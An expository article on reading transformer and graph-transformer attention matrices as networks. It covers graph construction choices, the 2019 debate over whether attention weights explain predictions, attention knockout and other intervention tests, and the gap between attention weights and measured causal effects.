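# Attention Graphs: Reading the Attention Patterns of Transformers and Graph Transformers as Networks

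## How an attention matrix becomes a graph

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items together and lets each item draw on the others through an operation called attention. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each time a transformer runs, its attention layers produce tables called attention matrices, whose numbers measure how strongly each item draws on each other item. Each matrix describes a network, with the items as nodes and the numbers as weights on the links between them. Researchers have therefore studied attention with the tools of network science, looking for hubs, clusters and paths. How much they can learn about a model this way depends on whether the structure of attention shows what determines the model's output.

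Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They hoped attention would make models easier to interpret, since many heads seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. Researchers have argued ever since about whether it does.

### From text to attention weights

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes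 it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Only attention carries information from one position to another, so people use it to map that flow.

Attention begins by multiplying each position's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The score between positions i and j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the key's length. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by the row's total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. The output at position i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For the whole sequence at once:

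$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a key. The softmax term is the attention matrix, A. Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d_k because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large values would make the softmax gradients too small to learn from.

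Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. A model with L layers and H heads per layer therefore produces L × H attention matrices for a single input. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, with keys of length 64. Models that generate text apply a causal mask, which sets the score for every later position to minus infinity before softmax, so that a token gives exactly zero weight to anything after it.

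Take the four tokens "The dog barked loudly" and some invented scores for one head. Suppose that "barked" scores 0 with "The", 0.69 with "dog" and −1.10 with itself. The exponentials are 1, 2 and 0.33, their total is 3.33, and the weights come to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. With the other rows filled in the same way, the matrix might be:

| | The | dog | barked | loudly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
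| dog | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| barked | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| loudly | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

To turn this into a directed graph, make each token a node and each nonzero entry an arrow:

```
The     →  The 1.0
dog     →  The 0.6   dog 0.4
barked  →  The 0.3   dog 0.6   barked 0.1
loudly  →  The 0.5   dog 0.1   barked 0.3   loudly 0.1
```

Row i attends to column j, so the arrow runs from i to j. Information moves the opposite way, from j to i, because position i takes in j's value vector. Some authors draw the arrows in the direction of the information instead.

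A node's in-degree is the total weight of the arrows pointing to it, or the sum of its column. "The" has an in-degree of 2.4 and "loudly" has 0.1. The causal mask accounts for most of what makes "The" look like a hub, since all four tokens can attend to it and only one can attend to "loudly". If every token spread its attention evenly over what it could see, "The" would still have an in-degree of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.1.

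A path is a chain of arrows, such as "loudly" to "barked" to "dog". Information needs two layers to travel a two-step path like this one, because all the arrows in a layer act at once. Edge density is the share of possible edges that the graph contains. Softmax gives every visible token some positive weight, so the density of an unpruned attention graph depends only on the mask and the length of the input.

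### Attention as message passing

Researchers developed graph neural networks (GNNs) for data that come as graphs, such as molecules or citation records. A GNN layer updates each node from its neighbours by a procedure called message passing. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, matches that procedure to attention one step at a time:

1. **Message.** In a GNN, a learned function of two nodes' vectors gives the message from neighbour j to node i. In a transformer head, the message is j's value vector multiplied by the weight A_ij.
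2. **Aggregation.** A GNN node combines its incoming messages by an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum. Attention also takes a sum, over all j.
3. **Update.** A GNN applies another learned function to the node's old vector and the combined message. A transformer adds the attention output to the residual stream and applies normalisation and the MLP.

A GNN layer and an attention layer differ only in which nodes they sum over. A GNN sums over the nodes that share an edge with i, while unmasked attention sums over every position. An unmasked transformer layer is therefore message passing on a complete graph, in which every node has an edge to every node. *X-LogSMask* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem for the standard encoder layer. Under a causal mask, the graph keeps only the edges from each token to itself and to earlier tokens.

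Attention fits the usual definition of message passing only after a small adjustment. In that definition, a message depends only on the two nodes and the edge between them, but softmax divides by a total over the whole row, so A_ij changes when a third token changes. One can sum the exponentiated scores and the values weighted by them separately, then divide in the update step. Either way, the attention graph is part of the mechanism because its weights multiply the value vectors, but an edge with a large weight may still have little effect on the answer.

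A graph can also determine an attention pattern. Masking out every pair of nodes that has no edge in the input graph makes each node attend only to its neighbours. The result is a graph attention network, which Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Graph Attention Networks* shortly after the transformer. Their original version shares the transformer's structure but scores each pair by joining the two nodes' vectors and feeding them to a one-layer network, instead of using a query-key dot product.

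### Graph transformers

A graph transformer is a transformer whose input is a graph, with nodes in place of tokens. Unrestricted attention ignores the graph's edges, and the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) calls how to include them the central question in designing these models. One way is to give each node an encoding of its position in the graph, often taken from the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian (the matrix of node degrees minus the matrix of edges). These encodings serve the same role as word order in a language model.

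The other common way is to add a bias matrix B to the scores before softmax, in the form that *Generalizable Insights for Graph Transformers in Theory and Practice* (2025) uses:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}+B\right)V$$

If B is zero everywhere, this is ordinary attention. If B is minus infinity for every pair without an edge, each node attends only to its neighbours. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) builds four models from the same transformer code, varying only the attention. The first uses fixed weights over neighbours, and the second learns its weights over neighbours. The third learns weights over all nodes, with a bias of one divided by the shortest-path length. The fourth learns weights over all nodes with no bias.

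A bias can act almost like a hard mask. In X-LogSMask, the bias is the logarithm of the normalised edge weight, with 10⁻³⁰ standing in for a missing edge, and the formula divides it by the square root of the head's width. At a width of 64, a missing edge then multiplies the exponentiated score by about 0.0002, though a strong enough match between query and key could still outweigh the bias.

The computation required for all-to-all attention grows with the square of the number of nodes, so graph transformers do best on small graphs where distant parts interact, such as molecules, and struggle on graphs with millions of nodes. *A Survey of Graph Transformers* (2025) treats the attention matrix as an alternative adjacency matrix, the table of which nodes share an edge. Graph transformers are particularly useful for studying attention because an analyst can compare the attention matrix with the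 input graph's own adjacency matrix, which ordinary text doesn't have.

### Choices in building the graph

Two analysts can build quite different graphs from the same model and input. Four works on unrelated problems show the range. El and colleagues study node classification, *Geometry of Reason* (2026) covers recognising valid mathematical reasoning, *HalluZig* (2026) covers detecting hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or unsupported), and *Attention Graphons* (2026) describes what attention in graph transformers looks like in the limit of large graphs.

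| Work | Weights | Heads | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and colleagues | After softmax | Plain average per layer | All, with direction |
| *Geometry of Reason* | After softmax | Average weighted by attention mass | All, without direction |
| *HalluZig* | After softmax | Plain average per layer | Top percentile of weights only |
| *Attention Graphons* | Before softmax | One graph per head | All, without direction |

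All four use tokens or input nodes as the nodes of the graph. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) uses attention heads instead, so a model with 12 layers of 12 heads becomes a graph of 144 nodes. Its edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, so the graph has no cycles. Attribution graphs use interpretable features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that researchers can tie to a concept. A hub is therefore a word that receives a lot of attention in the first kind of graph, a head with many strong connections in the second, and a concept that feeds many others in the third.

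Using scores from before softmax keeps information that softmax compresses, but these raw scores are comparable only within a row. Adding the same constant to every score in a row does not change the model's output, because softmax cancels it. Elhage and colleagues note that there is no clearly right way to normalise the scores. *Attention Graphons* makes the score matrix symmetric, on the grounds that attention with shared query and key weights is already symmetric and that learned symmetric attention works well in practice. But when a model's queries and keys differ, symmetrising mixes scores from different rows, and the constants that softmax would have cancelled end up in the graph.

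Averaging heads also has a drawback, because it can produce a pattern that none of the heads has. If one head attends only to the previous token and another only to the first token, their average splits its weight evenly between the two tokens. El and colleagues checked for this in one-layer models with two heads. They found that the heads' weights never correlated negatively, and took this as support for a plain average. That is reasonable for models of that size, but it is weak evidence for averaging the 32 heads in a layer of a large language model.

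Thresholding makes a dense graph readable and makes edge density a meaningful measure. In the four-token example, a cut-off of 0.3 keeps seven of the ten arrows and a cut-off of 0.5 keeps four. Any cut-off treats weak edges as noise, even though the effects of many weak edges can add up when they act in the same direction.

Analysts usually drop the direction of edges because the standard theory of the graph Laplacian assumes undirected edges. Under a causal mask, the order of the tokens still shows which of two attended to the other, but a node's degree in the undirected graph mixes the attention it gave with the attention it received. In a graph transformer with no mask, the difference between "i attends to j" and "j attends to i" cannot be recovered.

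Most graph measures also depend on the number of nodes and edges, so two prompts can differ in a measure such as clustering only because one is longer. *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment* (2025), which compares transformers with human brain networks, corrects for this by generating a set of random graphs for each real one, with the same number of nodes, density and distribution of weights. It then expresses each measure as a distance from its average across the random graphs.

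### What a weight leaves out

Elhage and colleagues split an attention head's computation into two parts that can be studied separately. The query and key matrices determine where the head attends. The value and output matrices determine what it copies from there and how it writes the result into the residual stream. An attention graph shows only where the head attends, not what it copies or how it writes the result.

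Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to token a and 0.2 to token b, but token a's value vector has length 0.1 and token b's has length 1. Token a then adds a vector of length 0.08 and token b adds one of length 0.2, so the edge with the smaller weight contributes more. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this pattern in BERT, an early Google language model. BERT's heads put large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Over 992 Wikipedia passages, the weight on that token and the length of its transformed value vector had a rank correlation of −0.69. The small vectors largely cancelled the large weights, so a token that dominated the attention graph contributed little. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

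Direction matters as well as length. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, project each weighted value vector onto the output it helps to form, which gives a contribution with three factors:

$$c_{ij}=A_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

Here ṽ_j is the value vector after the head's output matrix, and o_i is the output at position i. The contributions to a position sum to 1, as attention weights do, but a contribution can be negative if a token's vector points against the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the attention weight alone explained 5.5% of the variance in contributions. The low figure is largely due to the first token in the sequence, which is an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention but has little relevant content. For all other tokens, the weight alone explained 45% of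 the variance, and the weight multiplied by the alignment explained 83%.

These percentages compare the weight with a quantity that includes the weight as a factor, so they don't establish on their own which measure is better. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also ranked tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. Across four language models, ranking by contribution weights identified the important tokens best, and ranking by raw attention weights did worst. The main tests left the attention sinks intact because removing them would have distorted the comparison.

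Even a perfect measure of contribution covers only one layer's output. That output is added to the residual stream, where later heads and MLPs may use it, leave it unused or cancel it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons erase what earlier layers wrote by reading it and writing back its negative.

The graph also doesn't show why the head attended where it did. From the second layer on, queries and keys contain information that earlier heads moved between tokens, so a token can affect a later attention pattern without receiving any weight in it. Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a one-layer model without MLPs is run once to record its attention patterns, then again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the output is a linear function of the tokens, which is far easier to analyse. Taking an attention graph as given freezes the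 patterns in the same way, so the analysis leaves out how the model computed them.

### Description, prediction and intervention

Claims about attention graphs come in three strengths. The weakest describe a structure, for example by reporting that a few tokens have a high in-degree. Stronger claims use the structure to predict something else, such as whether an answer is false. The strongest rely on intervention, in which the analyst changes the attention and observes whether the output changes. Only an intervention directly tests whether the output depends on the structure. A structure can predict an error without causing it. For example, a hard question might both scatter a model's attention and make an error likely.

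*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. (This is Shruti Joshi; the message-passing paper is by Chaitanya Joshi.) The lowest rung is association, which covers description and prediction. The next is intervention, and the top rung is counterfactual claims about what would have happened on one particular input. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. For example, if activity in one of a model's layers predicts whether it will refuse a request, we can conclude that the information is present in that layer, but not that the layer produces the refusal. Interventions also have limits. If removing a component changes the output on the tested prompts, other components may still matter as much, and the effect may differ on other prompts.

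Associations are especially easy to find in attention because there are so many heads and measures to search. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that interpretability research generally tends to produce false positives. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads, with five graph measures for each head, has 5,120 possible correlations to test. If none of them were real, about 256 would still pass a 5% significance test without a correction for multiple comparisons.

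Prediction and intervention can even give opposite results. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. The training strings fitted two rules equally well, so a model could learn to check either that there were as many opening as closing parentheses or that they nested properly. Strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but don't nest, showed which rule each model had learned.

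Some models had heads whose attention, on strings like those in training, separated the positions where the nesting was broken from those where it was intact. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule, so the attention pattern predicted how a model would behave on new kinds of strings. The researchers then forced every head to attend evenly to all earlier tokens. Models whose heads consistently picked out the broken positions followed the rule less often after this change, as one would expect if the heads implemented the rule. The other common type of head switched between broken and intact positions depending on how the string ended. Models with that type followed the rule *more* often after the change, so the pattern had hindered them from following the rule even though it was a good sign that they would.

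Spreading attention evenly reduced the models' accuracy by only 0.6% on average on strings like those in training, but it had large effects on the new strings. The two effects correlated only weakly (0.24). Someone who had tested only on familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

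## Testing attention weights by changing or removing them

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tested their parentheses models by forcing every head to attend evenly and observing how the models behaved. Much of the reasoning behind such tests comes from three 2019 papers on text classifiers that disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions.

### The dispute of 2019

The three papers mostly studied recurrent networks, the standard models for text before transformers. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary called a hidden state. A common version, the bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads in both directions and produces one hidden state per word. A single attention layer then weights the hidden states, and a final layer turns their weighted average into a prediction. For a yes-or-no question, the prediction is

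$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where h_t is the hidden state at word t, α_t is its attention weight, θ is a learned vector, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers often printed the weights as a heatmap over the words and took the darkest words as the reason for the prediction.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) set two conditions for reading a heatmap as an explanation. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both conditions on film reviews, news articles, medical records, question answering and sentence-pair inference.

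They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how much a small change to each word would move the prediction, and with the effect of deleting each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. On most of the classification tasks, the average τ between LSTM attention and gradients was between 0.35 and 0.47, but for telling hockey posts from baseball posts it was only about 0.1. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes every word separately, τ rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. The weak agreement seems to come mostly from the LSTM, whose hidden state at one word also contains information from the words around it.

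They then kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output, even when one word had held most of the attention. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing a classifier's prediction by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no overlap, and it was often close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the model had attended to "waste", but an alternative set of weights that put the attention on "was" left the prediction at 0.01. Records of patients with diabetes were an exception, because a few words identified these patients and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

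Alternative weights are easy to find because the final layer uses only one number, the weighted average of the scores θ·h_t. The film reviews have 179 words on average, and many different sets of 179 weights give the same weighted average. Suppose the LSTM has spread information about the reviewer's hostility across the sentence, so that "waste" and "was" both score −4.6. All the attention can then move from one word to the other, and the prediction stays at σ(−4.6), or about 0.01.

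Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed weights instead of rearranging them. They set an item's weight to zero, scaled up the other weights so they summed to 1 again, and reran the final layer. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, into five or ten categories. Some models attended to individual words and others to whole sentences.

One recurrent model attended to the sentences of questions from Yahoo Answers. In 8.7% of cases, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the model's answer but removing a random other sentence did not. The reverse happened in 1.3% of cases, and in 89.6% neither removal changed the answer. A high weight was therefore a sign of importance, but removing the top-weighted sentence usually did not change the answer. Serrano and Smith suggest this is partly because several sentences in a question about sport may each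 be enough to show the topic.

Serrano and Smith also removed items one at a time, from the highest weight down, until the answer changed. Removing items in order of their gradients often changed the answer sooner. For every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In some recurrent models, they had to remove nearly every word before the answer changed. In models with no encoder to mix the words, the answer changed after far fewer removals, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

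Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, raised two objections to Jain and Wallace's argument. The first was that no model had produced the alternative weights. An attention layer learns its weights together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace had overridden them separately for each text, without showing that any single model could learn to attend that way. The second was that finding another explanation does not refute the original one. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "boring", a model may classify it as negative because it attended to "dreadful", even though attending to "boring" would have led to the same result.

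They argue that a fair test should first establish that the model needs attention at all. They retrained the classifiers with uniform attention weights and compared F1, a score that combines precision and recall. On two news datasets, F1 fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped those datasets, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

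The test also has to allow for chance differences between training runs. Retraining the diabetes model from different random starting points was enough to make its weights vary widely on patients without the diagnosis, so finding very different weights for those patients was less impressive than it had looked.

Finally, they trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. For each text, the training minimised

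$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\parallel\alpha_b)$$

where b is the original model and a is the new one. TVD measures how far apart their predictions are, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets how strongly the training rewards different attention. This worked, which supports Jain and Wallace. On film reviews, one such model matched the original's F1 with a divergence of 0.41 between their weights. But Wiegreffe and Pinter found that changing the attention cost more in accuracy than the text-by-text search had implied.

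They then asked whether the new weights were as informative about the words as the original ones. They trained a simple network that processes each word on its own and made it combine the words using weights from different sources. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
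| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. It did much worse with the adversarial weights on three of the four tasks, and on two of those it did worse than with uniform weights. On the anaemia task, the adversarial model's weights had stayed closer to the original's.

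The original weights therefore pick out informative words, but weights that are useful to another network don't necessarily show what the original model relied on. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes what produced the output. They advise against treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

Later work narrowed the dispute but did not settle it. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial training failed to produce different weights on question answering and sentence-pair inference tasks, so attention may be easy to manipulate mainly in simple classification. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against attention weights in transformers are mistaken. They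 isolate a component of the attention matrix that they find necessary and sufficient for predicting the output in tasks that depend on context. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

### Cutting an edge in a transformer

The 2019 results apply only partly to transformers. An LSTM passes information between words before attention is applied, so setting a word's attention weight to zero leaves traces of that word in its neighbours' hidden states. In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so cutting enough edges can stop one token's information from reaching another.

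Transformers are also harder to test for other reasons. The 2019 tests covered a single attention layer directly before the output, while a large transformer has dozens of layers with many heads in each. If an analyst cuts an edge in one layer, the information may already have travelled in an earlier one. In the upper layers, each position mixes information from many tokens, which methods such as attention rollout try to trace back to the input. A language model also chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens, which probably makes it harder for very different weights to give the same output.

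To cut the edge from position i to position c, the analyst sets its score to minus infinity before softmax, as the causal mask does for later tokens, and the edge's weight becomes zero. Softmax then divides the other exponentials by a smaller total, and every other weight in the row grows by the same factor:

$$A'_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}}{1-A_{ic}}\qquad (j\neq c)$$

In the four-token example, "barked" gave 0.3 to "The", 0.6 to "dog" and 0.1 to itself. Cutting its edge to "dog" raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25. The cut removes one value vector and multiplies the other weights by 2.5, and either change could affect the output. Cutting an edge with a weight of 0.05 would raise the others by only about 5%. Setting the weight to zero *after* softmax would leave the others at 0.3 and 0.1, but this tends to shrink the head's output. Serrano and Smith rescaled their weights to avoid outputs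 of a size that never occurred in training.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) calls this method attention knockout and uses it to trace how a model recalls a fact. One of its prompts is "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should continue with "Apple". The subject is "Beats Music", and the other words express the relation. The model predicts the answer at the last position, so information about the subject must reach that position through attention.

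The researchers tested GPT-2, with 48 layers, and GPT-J, with 28, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model answered correctly. They cut the last position's edges to chosen tokens in every head, across a window of nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the model. Cutting the edges to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Cutting the edges to the relation words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the effect peaking in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject. In GPT-2, most of the subject information comes from the subject's final token. When the researchers kept that one edge and cut the rest, the prediction usually stayed the same.

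Knockout shows where information travels but not what it contains, so they combined it with other tests. They read the most likely words off the vector at the subject's final token and measured what share were related to the subject. Cancelling the early MLPs' output there reduced that share by about 88%, while cancelling the attention output reduced it by less than 30%. In 68% of GPT-2's prompts, the attention output at the last position had the final answer as its top word in at least one layer. Cutting the edges to the subject lowered this to 30%. On their account, early MLPs gather facts about the subject, the relation reaches the last position, and attention in the upper layers then extracts the fact that fits the relation.

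This account may not hold for every language model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs to recall at the subject's final token.

A knockout can also miss a real dependence if the information takes another route. When Geva and colleagues cut GPT-2's edges to the relation words in only one layer at a time, the probability hardly changed, so they cut edges across windows of layers instead. A knockout can overstate a dependence too. Cutting the edge to the first position lowered the probability substantially whichever token stood there. When they left that edge alone, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%, so part of the original effect came from the subject's position rather than its meaning. The relation and the subject still arrived in the same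 order.

### Attention between reasoning steps

Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked whether attention shows which of those steps matter. They studied 20 solutions, half of them correct, that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote for ten maths problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

They built an attention graph with sentences as nodes. The weight of an edge is the average attention between all pairs of tokens in the two sentences. A sentence's score is the average attention it receives from sentences at least four places later, which makes it a kind of in-degree. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few sentences, and different receiver heads tend to favour the same ones. The researchers used these heads to score the sentences, then compared the scores with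 two interventions:

- **Resampling.** They had the model rewrite the solution from a given sentence onward, 100 times, and kept the versions in which the new sentence meant something different. They compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the original sentence.
- **Attention suppression.** They blocked all attention to one sentence from later tokens, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed.

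One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20, which is wrong because the first digit needs only three bits. In sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal, which eventually leads to the correct answer, 19. Resampling identified sentence 13 as the turning point. Suppression linked the early doubt about "20 bits" to the later sentences in which the model detects and resolves the conflict.

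Across the 20 solutions, the three measures agreed only slightly. Attention scores had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with the effects of resampling and 0.19 with those of suppression. The correlation between the two interventions was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this agreement between the interventions substantial, since resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects that suppression tries to exclude. The correlations were positive in nearly every solution, so the relationship is probably real, but at about 0.2, a sentence's attention score is a weak predictor of how much that sentence matters.

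The measures agree better on some kinds of sentences than on others. Planning and backtracking sentences receive a lot of attention and have large effects under resampling. Sentences that check the model's work also receive a lot of attention, but their effects are small. Calculations receive little attention and have small effects under resampling. Yet when the researchers interrupted the model and made it answer at once, calculations affected the answer more than any other kind of sentence. A calculation's result may be essential to the answer even though the model would have reached that result anyway once it had the plan.

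Suppression stops the model from attending to one of its own sentences as it continues the text, which never happened in training. Resampling avoids this problem because the model writes every replacement itself, so Bogdan and colleagues used it to check the suppression results. Position also affects the attention scores. Early sentences compete with fewer others for attention, while late ones are closer to the sentences that attend to them. Leaving out the nearest sentences only partly corrects for this.

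### Training a model to use few edges

Another approach is to let the model adapt to the loss of its edges. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued training existing language models so that they would need as few edges as possible. They gave every edge a gate that is either open or closed:

$$G_{ij}\sim\text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)\big),\qquad \text{output}=\left[G\odot\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\right]V$$

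The gate G_ij is 1 with a probability that depends on the match between query and key, and is otherwise 0. The symbol ⊙ means that each gate multiplies its own attention weight. Unlike a knockout, closing a gate leaves the other weights in the row unchanged, so a token can attend to nothing if all its gates are closed.

The training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss at or below a target. A penalty enforces the target by automatically growing when the loss is too high and shrinking when it is below the target. Training therefore removes edges until removing more would push the loss above the target.

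GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its edges, which is fewer than ten per head in a passage of 64 tokens. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%. The target losses for the sparse models were slightly above the original losses, at 3.50 against 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 against 2.25 for OLMo. This makes perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, about 2% worse for GPT-2 and 4% worse for OLMo. OLMo largely kept its scores on a range of benchmarks.

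The sparse models were also easier to analyse. Draye and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on an altered prompt, to find which parts of a model a task depends on. In the sparse models, they needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections than in the original models to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. In a task where GPT-2 copied a string of letters, the remaining heads had a simple pattern in which each token attended to the token a fixed distance back.

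Draye and colleagues suggest that much of a transformer's attention computation is redundant. Their results show that a model can perform almost as well with very few edges, but they don't show that the original model made no use of the edges that were removed. The training changed the parameters, so the new model may do the same tasks differently. Their reason for training the model gradually supports this caution. They say that keeping only each token's largest weights in an already trained model breaks its performance. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies, because a sparse alternative doesn't refute an explanation of the dense model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the need for further training as the method's main limitation.

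### Deletion curves and measured effects

A deletion curve tests a whole ranking of tokens or image regions. The analyst removes items from the top of the ranking down and records the model's probability for its original answer after each removal. If the ranking is good, the probability falls steeply at first.

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9, and removing three tokens in order of attention lowers it to 0.8, 0.7 and then 0.2. Removing the same tokens in the opposite order lowers it to 0.3, 0.25 and then 0.2. Including the starting value, the probability curve averages 0.65 for the first order and 0.41 for the second, so the opposite order ranks the tokens better. Serrano and Smith's test recorded only the point on such a curve where the answer changed. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's tests of contribution weights use the same reasoning.

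The main risk of deletion is creating inputs unlike those the model was trained on. A sentence with half its words missing, or a photograph with blank patches, may disrupt the model's prediction regardless of what information was removed. Comparing the curve with one for random deletions helps, since those inputs are unnatural too, but losing a verb may still disrupt a sentence more than losing an adjective. Retraining the model on the reduced inputs would make them familiar, but the test would then be of a different model. Redundancy is another problem. If either of two words is enough for the answer, the curve falls only once both are gone.

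Attention weights also give almost no basis for a ranking when they are nearly equal. In *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs*, Behrad, Tuytelaars and Wagemans (2026) trained a graph attention network to judge an image's composition from its regions. When they trained it on scored paintings, its attention was nearly uniform.

Several studies from 2026 compare attention with measured effects, and they mostly find a poor match. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a transformer reads a sequence of numbers that describe an elliptic curve. The model attended most to the numbers at positions 11 and 13. Activation patching ranked position 31 first and position 13 second, although position 31 received almost no attention. Position 11 was not in the top ten. The attention weights correctly indicated that prime-numbered positions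 matter, but not which ones.

*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) finds a similar mismatch in a model whose layers also attend to the outputs of earlier layers. In the model's MLP parts, the current block of layers received 60% of the weight, and removing it lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.25. The original token embeddings received less than half as much weight, but removing them lowered the log-probability by 6.38. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) reports that switching off the heads whose attention best matched known gene regulation did not make a model of gene activity worse at predicting the effects of altering genes.

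A null result like that can mean that other components performed the same function or that the measure was too coarse to detect a change. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends using a continuous measure with room to rise or fall, comparing the head with similar heads, and testing on data that was not used to choose the head. The same precautions make sense for edges.

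Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, found that attention can predict measured effects well if an analyst combines the heads in a way other than plain averaging. They studied models that reason in text about an image. To measure how much a region of the image mattered, they used attention knockout to block it in every layer and head, then recorded how far the log-probability of the model's text fell. For the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, the plain average of attention over all heads scored 0.40 at predicting these effects, compared with 0.31 for random guesses.

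Kang and colleagues then used 2,000 examples, each with 32 random combinations of blocked regions, to learn how much weight to give each head's attention. The weighted sum reached 0.72, about the same as the best gradient-based method they tested, and took about a hundredth of the time. The attention matrices contained most of the information needed to predict the effects of blocking regions, but the plain average, which many attention graphs also use, lost it. However, the researchers trained and scored their method on those effects, so it would also learn to predict any distortion that the blocking itself introduces.

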